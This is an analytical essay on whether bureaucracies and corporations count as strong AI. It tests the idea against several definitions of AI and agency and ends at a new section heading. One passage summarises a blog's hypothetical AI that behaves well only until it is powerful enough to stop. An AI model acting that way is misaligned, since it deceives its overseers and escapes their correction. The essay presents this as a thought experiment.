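# Are bureaucracies and corporations a form of strong artificial intelligence?

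## What is claimed when a bureaucracy is called a strong AI?

Some writers hold that strong artificial intelligence already exists in the form of bureaucracies and corporations. "Strong AI" has two established senses. It can mean artificial intelligence that is as general and flexible as human intelligence or, in the sense that comes from the philosopher John Searle, a program that really has a mind.

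On 16 October 2012, a member writing as ialdabaoth posted *Using existing Strong AIs as case studies* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. ialdabaoth argued that human-programmed strong AIs already operate among us and that we call them bureaucracies. A modern bureaucracy, in this account, uses human brains as its "basic hardware and firmware" and borrows their ways of reasoning to make decisions for a corporation, a government, a charity or a political party. ialdabaoth admitted to "speaking from hunch" and asked readers for evidence either way. Readers received the post poorly, and GreaterWrong (2012), a mirror of the forum, lists it with a score of −12 and 14 comments. It is still a good place to start because it states the whole claim in a few lines and drew most of the obvious objections.

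### Bureaucracies, algorithms and black boxes

An organisation consists of people working under shared rules and roles, together with their records and tools. A bureaucracy is an organisation, or part of one, that decides by written rules, fixed offices and files. The classic description, *Bureaucracy* by the German sociologist Max Weber (1921), lists six features. Rules fix which office deals with which matters. Higher offices supervise lower ones and hear appeals against their decisions. Officials work from written files, have expert training, and owe the job their full working capacity. Finally, they apply general rules that a newcomer can learn, whereas a feudal ruler would have commissioned a trusted companion for each occasion.

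Weber found the same pattern in churches, parties and private firms as in the state, so ialdabaoth had good precedent for treating corporations and governments alike. Weber also observed that an office tends to continue under a new holder. The structure of rules, roles and channels of communication outlasts the people in it.

Suppose a woman applies to a benefits office for disability payments. A clerk checks her form against a list: proof of identity, proof of residence, and income below the limit. If a document is missing, the clerk writes to ask for it and sets the application aside for thirty days. Steps like these make up an algorithm, a finite list of definite instructions that anyone can carry out without ingenuity.

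Next, the clerk needs to know whether the applicant is able to work. The rules cannot settle this, so the clerk sends the file to a doctor. In programming, this step is a call, in which a procedure passes a question to something else and waits for the answer. The doctor is a black box to the procedure, a component known only by its inputs and outputs. The rules specify which form the doctor fills in, but not how the doctor reaches a judgement. When the form comes back, the algorithm resumes. A table converts the doctor's score into a weekly sum, a second official signs, and the money goes out.

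So the office works in some respects like a computer program, but whether it is also an agent is a separate question. An agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. The file represents the applicant's circumstances, the law supplies a goal (pay those who qualify and nobody else), and the payment is an act. But on a loose enough reading, a thermostat is also an agent, since it registers the temperature, has a setting, and switches the boiler on. Agency is therefore easy to attribute unless we specify how rich the representations and goals have to be.

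### Five premises

ialdabaoth credits bureaucracies with intelligence and with "rational, self-modifying goal-seeking behavior". Together with the word "human-programmed", that makes five separate premises, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The easiest part of the claim to grant is that organisations are artificial, since people wrote the law, the form and the table of payments. But ialdabaoth also writes that bureaucracies "have evolved" to exploit human decision-making towards their own ends. Both can be true, because officials may draft every rule without anyone designing the whole. Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so unplanned features do not disqualify something from being artificial. The premise does require that the rules people made, and not just the habits and good sense of the staff, account for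 much of what the organisation does.

To count as goal-seeking, an organisation would have to do more than produce a regular output, which even a vending machine does. It would need goals of its own, and it would have to keep pursuing them when circumstances or staff change. The strongest evidence would be an office that pursues something none of its members wants, or something that harms them. ialdabaoth asserts that bureaucracies often harm the people in them, but gives no example.

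To be rational, the office must use the information it has to choose actions that serve its goals. Suppose half of all rejected applicants win on appeal, and the office's files show this. An office that wants correct decisions would change how it makes its initial decisions. If it keeps rejecting the same kinds of applicants and paying for the appeals, it looks irrational, unless its real goal is to discourage applications. An observer can nearly always make an organisation seem rational by attributing a different goal to it. The claim that an organisation is rational can therefore be tested only if one specifies its goal before looking at its behaviour.

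Self-modification has to come from inside the organisation. The office changes itself, at least in a modest sense, when its own review unit studies the lost appeals and rewrites the doctor's form, but not when parliament, an outside body, amends the law. In a much stronger sense, self-modification means that each change makes the organisation better at making the next one. ialdabaoth does not choose between the two senses.

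Last comes the word "strong". A benefits office answers one kind of question, and plenty of ordinary software does that. Strong AI in the first sense needs range, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems about as well as a person can. Either some organisation has that range, or "strong" has to mean something weaker than it usually does. (One commenter offered "generalized strong AI" as a fallback.)

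The argument looks most vulnerable on a condition the post leaves unstated, that all five premises must hold of the same thing. The benefits office's rules are plainly artificial but simple, while the doctor is plainly intelligent but was not built by anyone. If the artificiality comes from the rules and the intelligence from the staff, no one has yet identified a single thing that is both artificial and intelligent. ialdabaoth replies that one can trace a brain's decisions to single neurons in the same way, while a commenter objects that corporate algorithms are "very simple" and consist mostly of calls to human black boxes.

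### What one would expect to observe

The first commenter to challenge the claim asked what one would expect to see if a bureaucracy were a strong AI, and expect not to see if it were not. The commenter did not demand a lot of data, only some sign that the claim was not a "floating belief", the forum's phrase for a belief that commits its holder to no particular expectation. In probability terms, an observation E supports the claim H only if P(E | H), the probability of E if the claim is true, is greater than P(E | not H), its probability if the claim is false. The larger the ratio of the first to the second, the stronger the support.

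ialdabaoth did offer a prediction. A bureaucracy that was a strong AI would be capable of self-reflection and would have an identity independent of the human "modules" inside it. It would show a kind of team spirit, which would pull its decisions away from the purely optimal and towards preserving that identity. It would have, in short, an identifiable "personality".

A critic answered that nobody who understood strong AI but had never encountered a bureaucracy would think of this test. ialdabaoth seemed to have started with a striking trait of bureaucracies and worked back to a definition. The trait also fails to pick out strong AI, the critic said, because nothing so far observed to reflect on itself is a strong AI. And the test omits what the critic took to be the basic criterion, being smarter than a human. Bureaucracies beat individuals at certain tasks, but so does weak AI, meaning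 software for narrow jobs. They also often behave in ways that would count as insane in one person with the same goal. ialdabaoth called the criticism "very plausible" and attributed the problem to being self-taught.

The critic seems right about the test. A regiment or an old law firm can keep a recognisable character for generations because it recruits similar people and trains them alike. That is about equally likely whether or not the organisation is a strong AI, so it is almost no evidence that it is one. The test also treats a departure from optimal choice as a mark of strong AI, which conflicts with the post's original claim that rationality is one. Finally, the test changes the subject, because self-reflection has more to do with whether an organisation has a mind, which is Searle's sense of strong AI, than with how wide a range of problems it can solve.

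Measurement is also difficult. Another commenter noted that animals and infants can be given the mirror test, which checks whether they recognise their own reflection, and asked what the equivalent for a bureaucracy would be and how one would tell team spirit in the organisation from team spirit that members and onlookers project onto it. ialdabaoth replied that this did not matter, because we accept other people as conscious based on their behaviour, without knowing the mechanism. That may be so, but we would still need to decide which behaviour to look for. The premises give better predictions than "personality" does. One could give the benefits office a new kind of case that its rules don't cover, or replace most of its staff and see how much of its competence remains.

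### Older versions of the idea

People compared organisations to artificial creatures long before there were computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described the state as an artificial man. He begins the *Introduction* by asking why we should not credit automata, engines that move themselves by springs and wheels, with artificial life. He then compares the parts of the state to those of a person: sovereignty is the soul, officials are the joints, reward and punishment are the nerves, counsellors are the memory, and equity and laws are "an artificial 'reason' and 'will'". The artificial man also has a goal, the people's safety. Hobbes says it exceeds the natural man in "stature and strength", but does not suggest that it is cleverer.

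Weber (1909) also described bureaucracy as a machine, telling an audience in *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909* that no machinery in the world worked as precisely or as cheaply as "this human machine". In *the machine metaphor*, a contributor to an online discussion list quotes a 1918 passage in which Weber calls bureaucratic organisation a "living machine" and warns that it is helping to build the housing of a future enslavement. Weber was impressed and worried by the machine's precision and control, neither of which requires it to be intelligent.

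Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came closer to the modern claim. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote of "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. He applied the description to organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings. He feared handing decisions over to machines, because a machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally and one that can learn may not decide as we would have. He thought it mattered little whether the machine's parts were metal or people. Yet he did not rate such machines highly as minds. He judged a machine for governing whole states, imagined by a French friar named Dubarle, too crude to show a thousandth part of a human being's independent purpose, and he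 saw the danger in what some people might do with it to others.

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life beyond all prediction, took place during the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. It produced, among other things, "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", namely markets and modern bureaucracies, with a relentless drive to expand. But Shalizi chose the word "drive" because "purpose" seemed too anthropomorphic, and added that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Shalizi thus rejected the premise about intelligence and did not commit to the one about goals, so the essay does not quite support a report by one of ialdabaoth's commenters that Shalizi believes the claim. DeLong, in *Þe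 Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, quotes a later essay by Shalizi and Henry Farrell that adds electoral democracy to markets and bureaucracies and likens all three to shoggoths, artificial servants that rebelled against their creators.

Another LessWrong post, *The UFAI among us*, goes further and calls corporations unfriendly AI (UFAI), meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Its author imagined an AI made of human beings, each doing part of a task, and concluded that most readers already belong to one, because a corporation fits that description. The author credited corporations with more intellectual capacity than a person, but thought them badly designed because they pass information down a hierarchy well and up it poorly, rather like the AI of the 1970s. Readers asked whether governments and religions would also count, and one wondered whether the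 term meant anything if any human group could qualify. The author admitted choosing "UFAI" more for emotional impact than for accuracy.

In *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post on the blog Quiet Babylon, Tim Maly discusses a hypothetical AI that Maly had been reading about. Its goal is close to human welfare but not identical to it, so it behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop. Maly argues that we already have such an AI, since the pursuit of profit improved people's lives for a long time and then perhaps no longer needed to. The blog Technoccult reposted part of the essay under the heading "Corporations Are 'Bad AI'", but Maly mostly likens AI to the whole marketplace of profit-seeking firms rather than to a single corporation. A market has no head office or files, and evidence about how markets behave does not carry over to a benefits office.

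Of these writers, only ialdabaoth combines the five premises, so the idea's long history supports the full claim less than it might appear to. One commenter on the 2012 post was suspicious of the history itself, because people have also described genes, or God and the Devil, as vast alien powers that use us for their own ends, and "the alien forces are completely different each time".

With artificiality largely granted, these are the criteria that remain:

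- goals: whether an organisation has ends of its own, distinct from those of its founders and members
- rationality: whether it chooses means that serve those ends
- self-modification: whether it can redesign itself, and get better at doing so
- intelligence: whether it matches or exceeds a person, and over how wide a range of problems
- the share of the work that procedures do, as against the people whom the procedures call
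- understanding: whether an organisation could have a mind in Searle's sense

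## Which definitions of strong AI would an organisation meet?

Whether a carmaker with a hundred thousand employees counts as a strong AI depends first on the definition, and the definitions in use differ more than their wording suggests. Some are about having a mind, while others are about range of ability or economic output. Several also contain a word, such as "machine", that decides the question regardless of what the carmaker can do.

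### A program with a mind

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "strong AI" to name the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle rejected both claims. He contrasted strong AI with weak AI, which treats the computer only as a powerful tool for studying the mind.

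The carmaker could think and still not meet Searle's definition of strong AI, which is a claim about programs. If it understands its customers because its analysts understand them, its understanding doesn't come from its program. For the company to meet the definition, its rulebook would have to produce understanding simply by being in operation, whoever or whatever carried it out.

Searle considered the human body a machine, and he thought a man-made machine could also think if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes thought. But he denied that running a program could ever be enough for thought. So a corporation is a strong AI in this sense only if Searle was wrong about programs and the corporation's rules are a program of the right kind.

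### Intelligence as flexible as a person's

Most people now use "strong AI" to mean a level of ability. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List (2021) defined it as "machine intelligence comparable in sophistication, flexibility, and/or generality to human intelligence".

On the most generous reading of the "and/or", a carmaker meets the definition through sophistication alone, because its planning is more sophisticated than any one person's. Flexibility is a harder test, but large firms have some. In the Second World War, carmakers switched to building tanks and bombers. Carmakers also do work as varied as fighting lawsuits, training apprentices and lobbying governments. However, people do all of these tasks, and the definition does not specify whether their flexibility counts as the firm's.

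Four years later, List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, described strong AI as artificial intelligence "more similar to human intelligence in its flexibility or generality". The change from "machine" to "artificial" removes one obstacle to counting the carmaker as strong AI. List treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a higher grade, which matches or exceeds human intelligence across many tasks. List thought strong AI was "increasingly becoming a reality" and gave chatbots as the example.

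### Agents

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses a much weaker definition. Something is an agent if it "can be viewed as" taking in information about its surroundings with sensors and affecting them with actuators, the parts that produce effects. The computer scientist Kuipers applied this definition to corporations in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), six months before ialdabaoth's post.

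Kuipers argues that a corporation is an intelligent agent in the textbook's sense because it has goals, stores knowledge and draws inferences. It makes plans to reach its goals and uses its resources to carry them out. It stores some knowledge in databases, reports and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its members. It draws inferences partly through fixed business processes. In other cases one person reaches a decision, and a suitable group of colleagues checks it against the corporation's goals and values before anyone acts.

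The organisation also has to be a different agent from the people who run it. Kuipers conceded that a tiny corporation has no agency distinguishable from its founders'. For large corporations, Kuipers cited Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. The firing shows that Apple was not identical to Jobs, but a critic could reply that the other senior managers fired him, not Apple as a separate agent. Kuipers anticipated this reply and compared the managers' political struggle to competition between neurons, in which one signal prevails and the others stop. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether groups have goals of their own.

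Being an agent in this sense does not make something a strong AI. The phrase "can be viewed as" is so permissive that a thermostat qualifies. Kuipers also thought that corporations, unlike people, are probably not conscious and have no imagination, meaning the ability to envision something that does not yet exist. Jobs could picture a product and insist on it, which Kuipers thought a committee could not do. The best-known argument for corporations as artificial agents therefore places them below individual people in one important respect, and it does not support calling them strong AI.

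### Artificial general intelligence

AI companies usually talk about AGI rather than strong AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Our carmaker outperforms any individual at making cars, but no single firm does most economically valuable work, which also includes nursing, farming, teaching and law. All firms together do most of it, but they are not one system.

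"Highly autonomous" is ambiguous when applied to a corporation. A large corporation qualifies if the phrase means that no outsider directs it day to day. But if it means that the system works without people, as it presumably does in a charter about AI, no corporation with employees qualifies. "Outperform humans" is ambiguous too, because the carmaker's performance is largely the work of its human employees.

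The charter's wording dates from 2018 and is still in place, but OpenAI has not always used it. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era". The launch materials included no test of the model against the charter's definition. Tech Trenches also relays a report that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A few of the largest corporations have already earned that much in a single year and would have counted as AGI before any software did, which is a good reason not to use profit as the test.

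A more careful definition is available. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reserve the term for an AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this with tests adapted from the ones psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
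- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, scored 27% and 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories.

The carmaker's score would depend on how it is allowed to answer. If it may send a bright employee to take the tests, it will score close to 100%, and it can send a specialist for a hard question. If every question has to go through the proper channels, its files should give it a good result on long-term memory, where the models do worst, but it would fail the tests of reaction time, because no answer could pass through those channels in a fifth of a second. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities. They are wary of tasks that it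 could solve by "compensatory strategies", and sending an employee looks like one.

They also specify that their standard is what well-educated individuals can often do, not what "a superhuman aggregate" of everybody's knowledge and skills could do. They are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". An organisation's usual advantage, knowing more in total than any one person, therefore doesn't count in its favour. However, this only sets the standard for the tests and doesn't determine who may take them. The plainer requirement at the start, that the candidate must be "an AI", excludes the carmaker.

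The result can also depend on whether a definition requires autonomous agency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts definitions of AGI into families and compares their results, notes that psychological definitions do not require it and do not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. These definitions therefore leave out the quality that Kuipers thought corporations had most clearly.

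### A score for any agent

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without reference to human beings at all. After reviewing definitions by psychologists, they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

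The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and the next reward. The reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing, so each environment brings its own goal with it.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
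- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the universal intelligence of the agent, is the sum of its weighted results over all the environments.

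In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can only choose "up" or "down", and it earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. The rewards halve each round so that the total stays within the definition's limit. Anybody would soon learn to alternate. A program that only keeps an average score for each action would not, because neither action is better than the other on average. Simpler environments count for more, and this one is very simple, so failing in it lowers an agent's score a lot. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

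The formula gives higher scores to systems that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it excels in only one complex environment and is useless in others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that tallies which actions have led to rewards. The rules of a benefits office, without the staff, would presumably score about as badly as Deep Blue.

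With its staff included, an organisation counts as an agent $\pi$. Legg and Hutter put no limits on how the agent works inside, and they mention that it could even be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". The agent and environment take turns, and the time between moves isn't counted, so a committee could deliberate for a month over "up" or "down" without penalty. Every corporation therefore has a universal intelligence, although nobody can work out its value.

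One reason is mathematical and applies to every agent. To know $K(\mu)$, we need to be sure that no shorter program describes the environment. We would have to run all the shorter programs and see what they produce, but some of them run forever, and there can be no general method for identifying which ones. $K$ is therefore uncomputable, although we can approximate it. The sum also includes infinitely many environments, so any actual test would have to use a sample. Legg and Hutter accept this and describe their formula as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test.

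The value $V$ is also hard to measure for a firm, because it is an average over many possible histories that all start from the same point. A program can be reset and run a thousand times, but there is only one copy of a given carmaker, and it can't be returned to its starting point. Its staff would remember the last trial, some of them would leave, and the experiment itself would change how the firm works. Somebody would also have to deliver a reward that the firm as a whole pursued, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

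Even an exact score would not settle whether an organisation counts as strong AI, because the scale has no threshold for it. The natural threshold would be the human score, which Legg and Hutter do not know. They suspect it may not be very high, since evolution adapted so much of the brain to the human senses.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The dispute matters a lot for corporations because firms do far better than individuals at handling tax codes and supply chains, which take very long programs to describe and so get almost no weight. Different weights could move a firm up or down the ranking relative to an individual human.

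### What "artificial" requires

Whether an organisation meets these definitions depends mostly on two recurring conditions. A strong AI has to be artificial, and it usually has to be a machine.

A sensible definition counts something as artificial if people made it or made the process that produced it, and corporations easily meet this definition. List points out that AI systems could evolve inside a simulated environment with no human designer, so requiring a designer is too strict even for software. Counting any intelligence other than a single human being as artificial is too loose, because it would include an ant colony.

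Danzig (2022), a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks this approach is misdirected. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, he argues that people call a system artificial mainly when it is new to them. Bureaucracies and markets once seemed unnatural and now seem ordinary, and he expects the same to happen with machine intelligence. This is a plausible account of how people react, but it doesn't help to classify anything, because it would mean that bureaucracies stopped being artificial once everyone got used to them.

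The word "artificial" is also ambiguous, which matters more because a firm's rules are man-made but its employees' intelligence is not. "Artificial" can describe either the thing that has the intelligence or the intelligence itself. In 2025 List defined AI as a capacity of "an artificial system", which applies the word to the system, and on that reading the carmaker qualifies. If the intelligence itself has to be artificial, only the part that the carmaker's procedures and software contribute can count.

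### Whether the parts may be people

Danzig quotes the US Department of Defense, which defines AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Every competent adult would meet this definition if it did not specify machines.

List proposes to define AI by what it can do, not by the technology that does it. Early AI researchers wrote explicit rules and symbols, and today's mostly train neural networks, but we call both AI and would presumably do the same with the next technology. This argument compares kinds of computing, and applying it to groups of people extends it considerably. List had already made that extension in 2021, however, writing that group agents, which are organised collectives that are agents over and above their members, "can be viewed as special cases of AI systems". Their hardware is social, while a robot's is electronic and an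 animal's is biological. List borrowed the term "social software" from the logician Rohit Parikh; it covers voting systems and other procedures that work like computations.

This is the most respectable support for ialdabaoth's claim, but it supports only the idea that corporations are AI of some kind, not that they are strong AI. In the same article, List wrote that strong AI on a par with human intelligence was "not yet a reality". Corporations had existed for centuries by then, so List evidently did not regard them as strong AI.

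The comparison is also weakened by a difference that List acknowledges in a footnote. Once people have built and started an AI system, it can run with little or no human input, but a group agent consists of people and cannot do anything unless some of them act. An employee also has all the intelligence we are looking for before joining the firm, whereas a transistor has none of the intelligence of the computer it belongs to. If we define AI purely by capacities, we cannot tell whether a firm is itself intelligent or only employs intelligent people.

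Judged by its capacities alone, the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton, was an excellent chess machine. But it played well because a chess player was hidden in its cabinet, and this discovery ruined its reputation. A corporation would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation, for much the same reason. The machine condition is meant to exclude such cases.

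### Building "generalised strong AI"

In the comments on *Using existing Strong AIs as case studies*, the person who suggested the fallback of "generalized strong AI" gave it no definition and added "or something". We can supply one. In the ability sense, a strong AI satisfies three conditions:

- Artificial: people made it, or made the process that produced it.
- Machine: none of the parts that do its thinking are people.
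- Human-level: its intelligence is about as flexible and general as a person's.

The definition of generalised strong AI drops the machine condition and keeps the other two. The carmaker meets this definition if its employees' intelligence counts as its own, but unfortunately many other things meet it too.

A married couple is a generalised strong AI under the definition as it stands. The partners have a contract that the state recognises, much as a corporation has a charter, and together they can cope with at least as wide a range of problems as either could alone. A city also qualifies, because people built it and somebody in it can solve almost any problem that a person can solve. Science qualifies too, because people devised its institutions, methods and journals, and it has a formidable record on unfamiliar problems. Markets are less clear. A market itself produces only prices and trades,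 which is very narrow. But if the intelligence of the participants counts, as it did for the carmaker, then markets qualify, and so does the Turk.

One remedy is to require a legal identity. Kuipers defines a corporate entity as a legal construct that consists of other intelligent agents and can own property, sign contracts and face prosecution. Science and the stock market can do none of this, but the test depends too much on how the law happens to treat an organisation. A shell company with no staff meets most of the definition, while a benefits office that is one branch of a ministry may not, although ialdabaoth would certainly want to include the office and exclude the shell company.

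Agency is a better condition. List's rough test for it is whether we need to attribute agency to a group to explain what the group does. Pedestrians who happen to be on a street fail this test. Workers on strike also fail it, although they share an intention, because we can explain the strike by what each worker wants and does.

Science fails this test. It has something like beliefs, in its textbooks, but nothing acts on its behalf to achieve its goals. A particular laboratory might pass. A city government passes because it is an ordinary bureaucracy, but the city as a place where people live does not. Markets fail because they have no aims, and Danzig himself calls them "mindless and purposeless". The Turk fails because its only agency is that of the player in the cabinet.

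A married couple is an awkward case because it can own a house, plan for retirement and act on the plan. But we can usually explain this by what the two partners believe and want, just as Kuipers could not separate a tiny firm's agency from its founders'. If that distinction seems too fine, we can also require that the agent be able to survive the replacement of its members. Apple meets this requirement, since it remained the same company without Jobs, but a couple does not, because replacing one spouse makes a different marriage.

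Generalised strong AI is best defined as a group agent that people created, that can outlast its members, and whose intelligence is about as flexible and general as a person's. This definition excludes most of what it should. It also makes the fallback harder for organisations to meet, because they must be shown to have agency.

A worse problem is that generalised strong AI may trivialise the original idea, an objection Searle made in another context. One reply to *Minds, Brains, and Programs* was that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal powers thought requires, and that this too will be artificial intelligence. Searle objected only that this "trivializes the project of strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces" cognition. The original thesis was interesting because it was precise enough to be false. Similarly, if employees' abilities count as the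 firm's, it is hardly a discovery that a large group of people has human-level intelligence, but if they don't count, the category could be empty. One commenter on the 2012 post suspected that most bureaucracies are "dumber than mice", so far as they exist at a higher level than their staff.

### Two other ways to group them

Some writers see a real likeness between organisations and AI without relying on the notion of strong AI. Danzig groups machines, bureaucracies and markets together as artificial intelligences, which all process information faster, more accurately or in larger amounts than a person could. They do this by reducing the world to a narrow kind of input, such as the pixels of an image, the boxes on a form or a price, and then looking for patterns in those inputs without understanding what causes them. Danzig compares this to Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses,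 and contrasts it with Newton's later explanation of why they do.

Our benefits office fits the description well, because it turns an applicant's circumstances into a score and matches the score to a payment. But Danzig applies the description mainly to the lower levels of a bureaucracy, since supervisors can add understanding from above. Danzig's artificial intelligences therefore make up for specific human limitations and leave what he calls conceptual thinking to people. That is nearly the opposite of strong AI, so including corporations among these artificial intelligences is no evidence that they are strong AI.

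Machines and bureaucracies have also become harder to group together since January 2022, when Danzig wrote that only humans still had insight into causes. Tech Trenches reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It is difficult to describe that as matching patterns without concepts. If that description no longer fits machines but still fits clerks' procedures, the two are less alike than they were.

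Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reverse the comparison in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treating AI as a new kind of social technology, alongside markets, bureaucracies and democracy. A social technology is a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. A large language model, for example, connects its user to the countless people who wrote its training text, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine.

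The members of this category all produce "coarse-grainings", simplified representations that discard most of the detail. Macaques do this on a small scale when they exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so that none of them has to remember every fight. Prices and official statistics similarly condense information from millions of strangers, and a language model condenses a vast body of text.

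This is close to Danzig's idea of reduction, but Farrell and Shalizi draw a stronger conclusion about agency. They deny that markets, bureaucracies or current AI have anything that deserves to be called intentionality, and they think it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. ialdabaoth wanted to count bureaucracies as AI, whereas Farrell and Shalizi treat current AI as no more of an agent than a bureaucracy.

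However, classing something as a social technology does not show that it isn't an agent. A general with an army, for example, reorganises relations among people and is also an agent. If List is right about group agents, a corporation is a social technology with goals. We can therefore agree with Danzig, and with Farrell and Shalizi, that corporations and language models belong in the same category without knowing whether either is an agent or how intelligent it is.

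### The definitions compared

The table gives the result for a large corporation such as the carmaker, along with the clause that decides it.

| Definition | Deciding clause | Does a large corporation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle: a program that really has a mind | It must have the mind because of its program | Only if operating by its rules is enough for understanding |
| List, 2021: machine intelligence comparable to a human's | "Machine" | Not if a machine's parts cannot be people |
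| List, 2025: artificial intelligence similar to a human's in flexibility or generality | "Artificial" | Yes, if it is enough that the organisation is artificial and its staff's abilities count |
| Russell and Norvig's agent, as Kuipers applies it | "Can be viewed as" | Yes, but so does a thermostat |
| OpenAI: autonomous systems that outperform humans at most valuable work | "Most", and "highly autonomous" | No single firm does |
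| Hendrycks and colleagues: an AI that matches a well-educated adult | "An AI" | No, though its employees would pass the tests |
| Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments | No limit on what is inside the agent | It has a score, but nobody can compute it and there is no pass mark |
| Generalised strong AI | Human parts allowed, agency required | Yes, if it is a group agent and its staff's intelligence counts |
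| Danzig: systems that reduce the world to narrow inputs and find patterns | No understanding of causes needed | Yes, at its lower levels, as AI but not as strong AI |
| Farrell and Shalizi: social technologies | Reorganises relations among people | Yes, and so does AI, but membership does not make either an agent |

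## Does an organisation have goals of its own, and does it pursue them rationally?

When a carmaker announces that it intends to sell only electric cars by 2035, the statement may describe what its directors intend or an intention that belongs to the company itself. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, listed a related question among the main disputes in their field: whether organisations are neutral instruments that people engineer to achieve a goal, or expressions of the vested interests and power structure of the wider society. Neither view gives an organisation goals of its own, because an instrument serves its makers and an arrangement of vested interests serves whoever holds them. Philosophers who believe in group agents argue that an organisation can have its own goals.

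### The argument from explanation

List gives the usual three conditions for being an intentional agent: representing how things are, having goals, and acting on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three. The carmaker seems to meet them too, through its sales forecasts, its plan and its orders to the factories. The conditions do not include consciousness.

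But it is hard to say when a forecast in a company's filing cabinet counts as the company's belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside. We can predict what a computer will do from the "physical stance", using the laws of nature and the state of its circuits, or from the "design stance", assuming that it will do what it was built to do. We can also take the "intentional stance", treating the computer as an agent and working out what an agent with its beliefs and goals would do.

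*Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) illustrates Dennett's three stances with examples about computers. The design stance is enough to predict that pressing the L key will put an L on the screen, but we need the physical stance to see that spilled water has disabled the key. Someone playing chess against a computer does best to take the intentional stance and assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an intentional system. Moen adds that the intentional stance is justified only where it predicts better than the alternatives. That excludes the thermostat, because anyone who knows its design can already predict what it will do.

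Dennett thinks that being predictable in this way is what makes something an agent, while List treats it only as good evidence that something meets the three conditions. List's argument that group agents are real has two premises.

The first premise is that we cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without attributing agency to them. In support, List points to social science. Economists explain firms with the same models of rational choice that they apply to individuals. Some scholars of international relations explain states in this way too, and modelled the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

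*Premise 2: if we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in believing it has that property.* We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields on these grounds. The justification is provisional because a better theory might explain the same behaviour without them.

If both premises are true, we are provisionally justified in believing that these collectives really are agents. Most of the dispute is about Premise 1. Treating a firm as a single rational agent may be convenient for economists but unnecessary, and if the firm's members or routines explained its behaviour well, we could do without it. Quarrels among the members are not enough to refute the premise. List allows for deep conflict inside a group agent, provided that we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does as a whole.

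### A panel that contradicts itself

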